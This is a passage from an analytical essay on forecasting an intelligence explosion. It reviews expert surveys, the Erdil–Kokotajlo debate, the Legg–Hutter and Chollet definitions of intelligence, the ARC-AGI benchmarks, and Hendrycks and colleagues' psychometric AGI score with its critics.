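*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 date for occupations as 122 years away. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. Each person gave three years, each paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The gap was much smaller at the 10% level, which the average reached in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

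The latest edition is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Respondents answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of those invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

Nobody knows what causes the gap. Grace and colleagues said so in 2023, and Portfolio reports that the cause was still unclear in the latest edition. They suggested several possibilities in 2023:

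- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then tried to name one of the last occupations machines would take over. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back.
- Some people may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task.
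- Some may have answered the question about occupations by predicting when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

The second explanation could be tested simply by putting the same preliminary questions before both wordings. But question order can't be the only thing that affects the answers. In 2023, some respondents gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, and others gave the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. Both groups were given the same definition, but the 50% date was 34 years away in one format and 17 in the other.

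An intelligence explosion mainly requires AI that can do AI research, so it may not have to wait for either milestone. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupations would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues nearly the opposite, that companies may automate AI research before most other work. AI research is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it. If this view is right, even 2042 may be a poor estimate of when an explosion could start.

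There is also good reason to think the surveys' dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little. Forecasts of progress in mathematics were also much too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

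### What the researchers think of an explosion

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how likely a version of the intelligence explosion argument was to be broadly correct. In this version, AI systems do nearly all research and development, which speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI. This feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance (41–60%) in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

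This is an explosion in technology, like the one Good predicted for science in 1962, so someone can accept the argument without believing that machines will become far more intelligent than people. Thorstad calls it a weakened form of the argument.

Separate questions covered what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrived. These are the median answers from 2023:

| | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
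|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans | 10% | 60% |

Over both periods, the researchers thought vastly better AI was less likely than explosive progress, so they did not treat the two as the same event. Their estimates for the first two years are also low, given that the question starts with a machine that already does AI research better and more cheaply than people. Most of them evidently doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow once machines outperformed the best human workers at every task.

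Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected machines that can do every task moved 14 years closer, but their answers about how fast AI would advance after that barely changed. The only median to move was the chance of vastly better AI within 30 years of such machines, which rose from 50% to 60% in 2022.

### Ege Erdil's two forecasts

A single forecaster can also give very different dates for different milestones without contradiction. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a debate between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above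 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Their main disagreement is whether better software would be enough. Erdil describes a scenario in which AI systems use a fixed supply of computing power and roughly fixed real-world data more and more efficiently, so that ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to give this a high probability, and in the debate put it at 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and expects progress to accelerate a lot afterwards.

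Erdil's two forecasts are consistent if either an explosion comes early or full automation takes much longer. Suppose an explosion before 2029 would certainly bring full automation by 2040. The 20% chance of an early explosion would then contribute 20 of the 50 percentage points implied by Erdil's 2040 median. The other 30 points must come from the 80% of cases with no early explosion, so the chance of full automation by 2040 in those cases is 30/80, or about 38%. Since that is below 50%, Erdil's median without an early explosion would be later than 2040.

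In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil expected full automation of remote work to take about another 30 years. Tamay Besiroglu, the other guest, said the date depended on whether AI had to do "literally everything" people can do remotely or only most of it. Erdil meant literally everything. The new date of 2040 is much sooner, even if "full automation" now covers only remote work.

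## Two formal definitions: Legg and Hutter, and Chollet

Comparing AI with people gives little idea of how far a machine has surpassed them. Two well-known proposed mathematical definitions of intelligence don't have this limit, but a different quantity would have to grow in an intelligence explosion under each. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter score how well a system achieves goals, while François Chollet scores how efficiently it learns.

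### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions from psychology and AI and drew out what many of them had in common: intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols mean the following:

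- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
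- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. Suppose there were only two environments, with descriptions of 1 bit and 2 bits. Their weights would be 1/2 and 1/4, so an agent that earned 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second would score (1/2 × 0.8) + (1/4 × 0.4) = 0.5.

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also reward choosing the simplest explanation. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weights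 also depend on the programming language that researchers use to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter admit that a different language could change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expect little effect on highly intelligent machines.

The formula strongly favours generality. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. Even if a program could describe chess in 100 bits, perfect play would add less than a billionth of a billionth to the total. A crude program that keeps statistics on which actions have led to rewards scores higher than Deep Blue, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

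This makes Υ hard to use for forecasting takeoff. A program brilliant at designing AI but useless at everything else would also score very low, yet it could start an intelligence explosion by building successors with much broader abilities.

### The most intelligent possible agent

No agent can score above 1 on Υ, because the total reward in each environment is at most 1 and the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1. The best possible agent is a theoretical one called AIXI. At every step, it considers all the environments that fit what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, works through every possible future, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

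Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. The same problem makes it hard to measure an agent's Υ. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but such a test can only estimate the true score.

In his 2012 paper, Hutter asks whether the maximum rules out an intelligence explosion. It does in a world where the only activity is tic-tac-toe, because players can easily learn a perfect strategy, and after that a faster computer only plays perfect games sooner. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end isn't feasible, so programs can only get closer to it.

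Suppose perfect chess has an intelligence of I = 1. Hutter points out that we could also measure a program's intelligence as 1/(1 − I), which ranks all programs in the same order:

| Intelligence, I | Distance from perfect play, 1 − I | Rescaled intelligence, 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Progress slows toward a ceiling on the first scale, but on the last, intelligence rises tenfold at each step and becomes infinite when play is perfect. Rescaling can also make an unbounded rise look bounded, which is a problem for Chalmers's argument.

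Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because a gain of 0.001 seems like a tiny improvement. He therefore doubts that the infinity on the other scale would be a real intelligence explosion. But he adds that tiny gains near the top might decide which agents survive or hold power. He compares this to a race decided by a split second, though he calls the analogy weak.

Chess provides a better example. Suppose one player makes a mistake on 0.1% of moves and another on 0.01%. Each makes 100 moves per game, and a player who makes a mistake loses to one who doesn't. The first player makes a mistake in about 10% of games and the second in about 1%. Their accuracy differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but in games that aren't draws, the second player wins roughly ten for every one it loses. Outside games, the importance of a small gain in accuracy depends on how much harm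 the remaining mistakes do.

It also matters how close we already are to maximum intelligence. If we are close, even machines with enormous computing power might be more intelligent than us but still comprehensible. Hutter doubts that we are close but can't rule it out. He expects computing speed to explode, perhaps this century, but thinks intelligence may not.

Hutter also finds an intelligence explosion implausible if the supply of computing power is fixed, even if algorithms improve. This conflicts with the scenario that Erdil and Kokotajlo debated, in which better software alone is enough for an explosion. The maximum doesn't settle their disagreement, because nobody knows how much closer to it better software could bring today's machines.

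### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet, an AI researcher known for the programming library Keras, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky quoted and answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet first argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing averaged over all possible problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus.

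Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds in which the past gives no information about the future, and we don't live in such a world. Legg and Hutter had already given a similar answer, since their formula doesn't weight all environments equally.

Yudkowsky uses coin tosses to show how one method can be more general than another. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works well for only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession can learn any bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives the chance of heads as

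(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the estimated probability of heads is about two thirds. A person is more general still, because they can also notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. None of these methods is best in every possible world, but some work in far more of the situations we meet. This convincingly answers Chollet's first argument.

His second argument is that intelligence depends on its surroundings. He writes that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape", and that people with very high IQs don't take over the world. He concludes that an AI with a superhuman brain would probably achieve no more than a clever person does today. As in the narrow-band argument, Yudkowsky answers that people all have much the same brain, so the limits of the cleverest are a poor guide to what a far larger or faster mind could do, just as the achievements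 of the cleverest chimpanzees would have been a poor guide to what humans could do. An AI could also learn from the internet, so it wouldn't be as deprived as a human raised in the jungle.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems, including with tools. The jungle example shows that techne depends on culture, but not that greater cognitive capacity would be of little use to a machine that already had access to our culture.

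Chollet's third argument is that no single person can build an AI as intelligent as a human, because that takes a whole civilisation, and that a single AI won't be able to build one more intelligent than itself either. This is the gap in Good's argument, since a machine could outperform any one person without outperforming a research community.

Yudkowsky gives examples of one mind beating many at board games. Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. But thousands of people can't easily share the work of choosing one move, whereas researchers can divide up a scientific problem. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself, surpassed everything people knew about the game in three days. But Go offers unlimited practice with a clear winner each time, which most research doesn't.

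Finally, Chollet argues that science and technology already improve themselves, yet progress in science is roughly linear because bottlenecks hold it back. Yudkowsky objects that the world economy has grown exponentially. He broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, but he blames human bureaucracy and doesn't expect a single AI to have the same problem.

Yudkowsky also accepts that bottlenecks would reduce the benefit of faster thinking. He suggests that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, progress might speed up by only 50 times. Even that is very optimistic if the time spent waiting is fixed, because thinking would have to take up 98% of research time. But like Loosemore and Goertzel, he expects fast thinkers to choose quicker experiments, which would reduce the waiting.

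The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was annoyed by the essay's use of the "no free lunch" theorem but found some valuable criticisms in the essay, which seems fair. Chollet gives good reasons to think that a machine would need access to human knowledge, help from other systems and time for experiments. These needs could slow an intelligence explosion but don't make it impossible.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

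In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned to do so, which is evidence of a general ability to learn, but a chess program may play well without that ability.

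Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system has before training starts. Experience is the new, relevant information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution goes beyond the system's starting knowledge and the simplest rule that fits the training examples. Chollet weights each task by its value and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

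Suppose two systems reach the same skill at an equally difficult task. Both start with prior knowledge of 0.1, but the first needs experience of 0.1 and the second needs 0.7. The first is four times as intelligent on this task, because its prior knowledge and experience total 0.2, while the second's total 0.8.

This definition weakens part of Chollet's own 2017 essay. It counts culture and upbringing as experience, so a person raised in the jungle would have fewer skills but would be just as intelligent if they learned as efficiently from their surroundings. Chollet also accepts in 2019 that a system could be more intelligent than people by learning more efficiently or across a wider range of tasks.

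Chollet's definition also weakens Yudkowsky's Go example. AlphaGo Zero became a superb player in three days, but it played a huge number of practice games in that time. By Chollet's standard, that means it was not an especially intelligent learner.

Chollet doesn't claim that this is the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, similarly holds that efficient learning is certainly a sign of intelligence, but that the everyday idea probably includes more.

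### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a test to go with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Solving the puzzles doesn't require language or schooling, only the basic understanding of objects, goals, numbers and shapes that Chollet thinks people are born with.

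ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small interactive games that have no instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it scores each level of a game as

(human's actions / AI's actions)²,

where the human is the second-best of ten first-time players. If the human needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1%. The score for a level can't exceed 100%, so an AI gets no credit for being more efficient than this player. The test can therefore show AI catching up with people, but not an explosion beyond them.

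AI caught up very quickly. In March 2026, the best model scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, along with 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% in the standard setup. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% with a different setup, called a provider adapter. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100% with an adapter by December.

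The setup matters because it affects what a model can remember. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% when the test software discarded its reasoning after each action and 38.3% when OpenAI's software kept the reasoning and summarised older material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings like these, but not software written specially for the test. In effect, he treats ordinary memory tools as part of the system whose intelligence is being measured.

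A high score on these tests doesn't give a value for Chollet's formula, because the tests control how many examples a system gets during a puzzle but not what it learned beforehand. Chollet's 2019 guidelines advise against using such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes, and language models were trained on much of the internet.

Practice on similar puzzles may also explain some of the gains. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 when a Witness game combined rules in a less familiar way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader concern that ARC-AGI may measure skill at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

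*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, and treats this as support for Chollet's approach. But the paper compares cost, while Chollet's formula counts only information. A system could learn from very few examples and still need an enormous amount of computing power.

More recently, Chollet has argued that simply making models larger has reached its limits and that AI has to adapt to new problems, as The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports. This view is about how to build general AI and is compatible with either a fast or a slow takeoff afterwards. On recursive self-improvement, his stated view is still that of the 2017 essay, that civilisation has long been improving its own intelligence and will continue to do so with AI at a roughly linear pace.

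### Faster copies and better learners

By Legg and Hutter's definition, a program is no more intelligent than an identical copy running on a chip one-tenth as fast. The environment waits for the agent to act before it responds, so two programs that make the same choices earn the same reward.

Legg and Hutter consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Yudkowsky's definition, which divides by the resources used, would give the rat a higher score than the person.

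Speed does affect Υ if the environment keeps changing while the program thinks, because the faster copy would then usually earn more.

Chollet's formula ignores speed too, but he suggests that researchers could add time, computing power, energy or risk to it. If they added time, the faster copy would count as more intelligent. On ARC-AGI-3, which counts only actions, the faster copy would get the same score unless it used its speed to think harder before each move.

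The two definitions differ most over knowledge:

| Change to a system | Legg and Hutter | Chollet |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chip, same choices | No change | No change |
| More built-in knowledge that is useful in many environments | More intelligent | Less intelligent, unless it also learns better or needs less experience |
| Same skills from fewer examples | Usually more intelligent | More intelligent |

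An intelligence explosion in Legg and Hutter's sense would require machines to get rapidly better at achieving goals across a very wide range of environments, whether through better reasoning, more training data or a larger store of knowledge. AIXI has the highest possible score on their measure, so either people would have to score far below it, or small gains near its score would have to matter a great deal.

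Under Chollet's definition, each machine would have to build a successor that learns more efficiently. A successor that was more capable only because it had ten times as much training data wouldn't count. There is probably a limit here too, because no learner can reliably work out an arbitrary hidden rule without examples. If a machine already needed only one example where people need three, it could improve further mainly by learning harder or more varied tasks.

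Even an explosion of this kind might not produce machines that make discoveries beyond human reach, as most people imagine it would. Chollet recommends comparing how efficiently two systems reach the same level of skill, such as that of a human expert. By this measure, a machine that became an expert in every science after reading one textbook on each would be vastly more intelligent than any person, yet it might not know anything that human experts don't. Whether machines will make such discoveries depends on the highest skill they can achieve, which Chollet calls their potential and treats as separate from intelligence.

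## A psychometric definition of AGI that counts speed and working memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts psychologists' tests of human intelligence for machines. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it scores AI systems against that standard from 0% to 100%. The score counts both speed and working memory as parts of intelligence, whereas Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence.

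### Ten abilities, ten points each

The definition relies on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which comes from factor analysis, a statistical method used to look for a few underlying abilities that could explain why people who do well on some tests also do well on others. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a single general factor, *g*, at the top. Most major intelligence tests now follow CHC theory.

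Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each of them ten points:

| Ability | Examples of the tests | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Advanced school exams in science, history and social science | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Answering questions about a long document, writing an essay | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
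| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic puzzles, visual patterns, planning a trip | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reordering a short list, following a long film | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story or procedure days later, in a new session | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil in one minute, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognising and generating images, rotating shapes mentally | 0% | 4% |
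| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, copying text, arithmetic, reaction times | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, the official page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed scores for only these two models. People have announced AGI without newer scores. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, did so on 6 September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra in mind. Gary Marcus, one of the definition's co-authors, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

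Another co-author, Adam Khoja, estimates a 50% chance that a publicly released model will score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). When the magazine AI Frontiers reposted this essay, Khoja added that newer models had increased his confidence in these dates.

### How faster chips could raise the score

GPT-5 scored only three of the ten points for speed, although it reads, writes and calculates much faster than people. Khoja and Hiscott explain that it was slower than people at some tasks that involve images, sound or using a computer. If faster chips alone raised its speed score to ten, its total would rise from 57% to 64%, but by Chalmers's stipulation it would be no more intelligent.

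Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the ten scores as well as the total, so a reader who agrees with Chalmers can leave speed out. GPT-5 then has 54 of the remaining 90 points, or 60%. Leaving out the speed score doesn't remove speed completely, because some other tests, such as listing uses for a pencil, also have time limits.

Counting speed creates a trade-off for models that reason at length before they answer. Longer thinking can improve their answers to hard puzzles, but needless thinking on simple tasks lowers their speed scores. A developer who changes one setting could therefore raise a model's reasoning score and lower its speed score.

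Copying a system does not raise its score, so a thousand copies of a system that scores 57% still score 57%, even though they can do far more research than one. The definition therefore includes only some of the machine attributes that Muehlhauser and Salamon add to human-level AI.

### Working memory and reasoning in people

There is good evidence that working memory and intelligence are correlated in people. David Wechsler's early intelligence test included a memory task because its results correlated with those of the other tasks. In this task, an examiner reads out a string of digits, and the person repeats them in the same order or backwards. Repeating them backwards requires the person to manipulate the digits as well as store them, and according to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, performance on this version is almost twice as closely related to intelligence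 as performance on the forward version.

*Intelligence, creativity, and cognitive control* reports a meta-analysis in which the average correlation between working memory and intelligence was 0.48. Squaring this gives 0.23, so each accounts for about 23% of the variation in the other. The correlation is considerably stronger, though still not perfect, when researchers combine several tests of each ability to reduce measurement error.

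Nobody knows exactly why working memory and reasoning are related. One hypothesis is that people reason less well when they can't hold enough information in mind. Researchers have tried to test this by checking whether working memory matters more on puzzles that require people to keep track of more information. Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021) simulated three versions of the hypothesis and found that it was compatible with almost any result, so these puzzles can't be used to test it. The human evidence therefore supports including working memory in a description of intelligence, but it doesn't show that enlarging a mind's working memory would improve its reasoning.

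### Do they go together in machines?

GPT-4 earned both available points for working memory with text but none of the ten for reasoning. GPT-5 earned the same two points for text and seven for reasoning. Adequate memory for short texts is evidently not enough for a machine to reason well, and reasoning can improve a great deal without a change in the memory score.

A weakness of this comparison is that the text tests use only short lists. GPT-5 could handle much longer documents than GPT-4, but that improvement counted toward its reading score instead. A larger working memory might have helped GPT-5 reason without changing its working memory score.

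The evidence from other experiments is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games when OpenAI's software kept its earlier reasoning, but in the experiments on context length, longer records sometimes made agents perform worse. Unlike psychologists, AI developers can change a system's memory without changing anything else, so the relationship between memory and reasoning in machines depends heavily on how developers build them.

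In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on other tests well, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such correlations may not hold for AI. They give every ability the same weight because they don't know which ones matter most in AI.

### Two systems that both score 80%

Two systems with the same score can differ greatly in what they could do for AI research. Suppose one can't store long-term memories and earns no points for speed, while the other can't see or hear. If both get full marks for everything else, both score 80%.

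The second system looks much better suited to AI research, which is mostly reading papers, writing code, planning experiments and interpreting results. A system that can't see a graph can still read the numbers behind it. The second system could also remember last month's failed experiments and avoid repeating them.

The first system would start every session with no memory of the last. It could keep notes and read them back, much as current AI agents do. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a workaround a "capability contortion" and expect it to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. That may be too pessimistic, since AI systems with poor long-term memory already complete research tasks that take experts hours or days. But running a whole research programme requires a person or an AI system to learn from months of results.

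The score doesn't show how much a system's slowness would hurt. A system earns no points for speed whether it takes 10% longer than a person on every speed test or a thousand times as long. The first would be a minor inconvenience, but the second would make the system useless for most research.

The example is slightly unrealistic, because some tests of one ability also require another. Eight of the ten points for working memory involve sounds or images, and two of the points for reasoning are for patterns shown as pictures. A real system without vision or hearing would also lose these ten points, so it would score at most 70%. The better AI researcher of the two would look clearly less intelligent by this measure.

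Even a model that scores 100% might not be able to do AI research, because the standard is a well-educated adult and most well-educated adults couldn't do the job. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "recursive AI", for a system that can do all the work of AI research and produce markedly better systems without human input. They say that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. The date of recursive AI matters more for forecasting an intelligence explosion than the date when a model scores 100%.

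### No score above the human level

The score can't measure performance far above the human level. A system earns the point for reading speed if it reads at least as fast as an average well-educated adult, and it earns no more for reading a thousand times faster. In one of the reasoning tests, a system receives full marks for doing better than 90% of people. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so the AI agents that have since resolved the Navier–Stokes problem couldn't score higher on that part.

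A score of 100% could therefore mark a starting point for takeoff, but the score can't measure an explosion. It would stay at 100% even if machines kept doubling their abilities after that. It could also level off below 100% if machines made enormous progress in mathematics and programming but still couldn't remember a conversation from two days earlier.

The starting point is also less precise than it looks, because the speed tests compare a system with the average well-educated adult, while some of the exams require marks that only about the top fifth of candidates achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the abilities tested. Many people with a university degree would therefore score below 100%.

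Removing the limit would require evaluators to choose a scale for every ability, and the growth of the total would depend on their choices. Suppose they gave one point for each multiple of human reading speed. A system that read at 1,000 times human speed would earn 1,000 points for this alone, ten times the current maximum for all ten abilities. If they instead gave one point for matching human speed and another for each tenfold increase, the same system would earn four.

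### The objection to equal weights

In *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), the linguist Brett Reynolds compares intelligence to a biological species. Members of a species share many traits, and mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry keep those traits together. Philosophers call this a homeostatic property cluster. On this account, general intelligence is a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that keep them working together, for example when conditions change or one ability is weakened.

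Reynolds objects that equal weights treat very different failures as equivalent. A slow system can still learn and reason if it has enough time, but a system that retains nothing can't build on experience. He suggests giving more weight to abilities closely related to general intelligence in people or that other abilities depend on. His example weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed.

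These weights don't fit Reynolds's objection very well. They raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 64%, even though GPT-5 has no long-term memory storage. They also give 87% to the imaginary system without storage or speed, and only 84% to the one without vision or hearing. Reynolds considers storage essential to general intelligence, but under his weights, lacking it lowers a score less than it did before. He describes the weights as illustrative and open to revision.

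His other proposal is more persuasive. Reynolds would teach a system something new, then test it again in fresh sessions after one day, three days and a week. He combines the share it retains with two other measures, which are how well its pattern of strengths holds up under changed conditions and how reliably it corrects its mistakes. The combined index is

(profile stability × retention × error correction)^(1/3).

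A system that scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 gets about 0.54. A system that retains nothing gets almost zero, however well it does on the other two. This scoring method is much better at detecting the weakness that worries Reynolds. The score is also relevant to self-improvement, since a system that can learn from its own experiments might not need people to retrain it.

### The objection to simple averaging

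An ordinary average lets a strength in one ability make up for a total failure in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces it with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the percentages for the ten abilities, and p controls how much low scores pull down M. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, and when p is −1, M is the harmonic mean. With only two abilities, scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. Fourati's overall measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

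The choice of method makes a large difference:

| | Equal weights | Reynolds's example weights | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 30% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 64% | 24% |
| No storage or speed | 80% | 87% | about 28% |
| No vision or hearing | 80% | 84% | about 28% |

(Fourati starts from an average of 58% for GPT-5, one point higher than the score in the first table.)

The methods give different estimates of both the level of machine intelligence and its growth, even from the same test results. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score slightly more than doubles with either set of weights, but it more than triples on Fourati's measure.

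An average can hide a serious weakness, as Fourati argues. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia. But Fourati's measure has two problems as a guide to takeoff. It gives the two imaginary systems the same score because it ignores which abilities are missing. It is also extremely sensitive to scores near zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose only improvement is that its storage score rises from 0% to 30%. Its ordinary average would rise by three points, but its score on his measure would jump from 24% to about 54%. A modest breakthrough in memory could therefore look like an intelligence explosion.

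Fourati argues that his measure agrees better with hard reasoning tests, since GPT-5's best score on ARC-AGI-2 was about 18%. This is weak support, because 18% on one test needn't mean the same as 18% on another.

### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against any single scale

A more radical criticism is that no set of weights could be correct. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that nobody can list and weight the vast number of possible goals and environments without making arbitrary choices. If one reasonable model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally reasonable model will give a very different result.

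Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that the usual choices of which abilities to test favour people. Humans learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic, and they can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A test based on what educated adults do well will treat those abilities as the important ones. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

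This matters for the intelligence explosion because exponential growth has to be growth in a measurable quantity. If systems can't be ordered from less to more intelligent, they write, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". Even if systems could be ordered, a claim of exponential growth would also need an agreed scale.

The argument is convincing against claims that intelligence as a whole will double every so many months. It is less damaging to Good's original argument, whose definition of ultraintelligence needs no weights. Good's argument can still hold if each successor is better at designing machines, even if it is worse at something else. There is no natural way to rank the two systems that score 80% by general intelligence, but one could still be clearly better at AI research.

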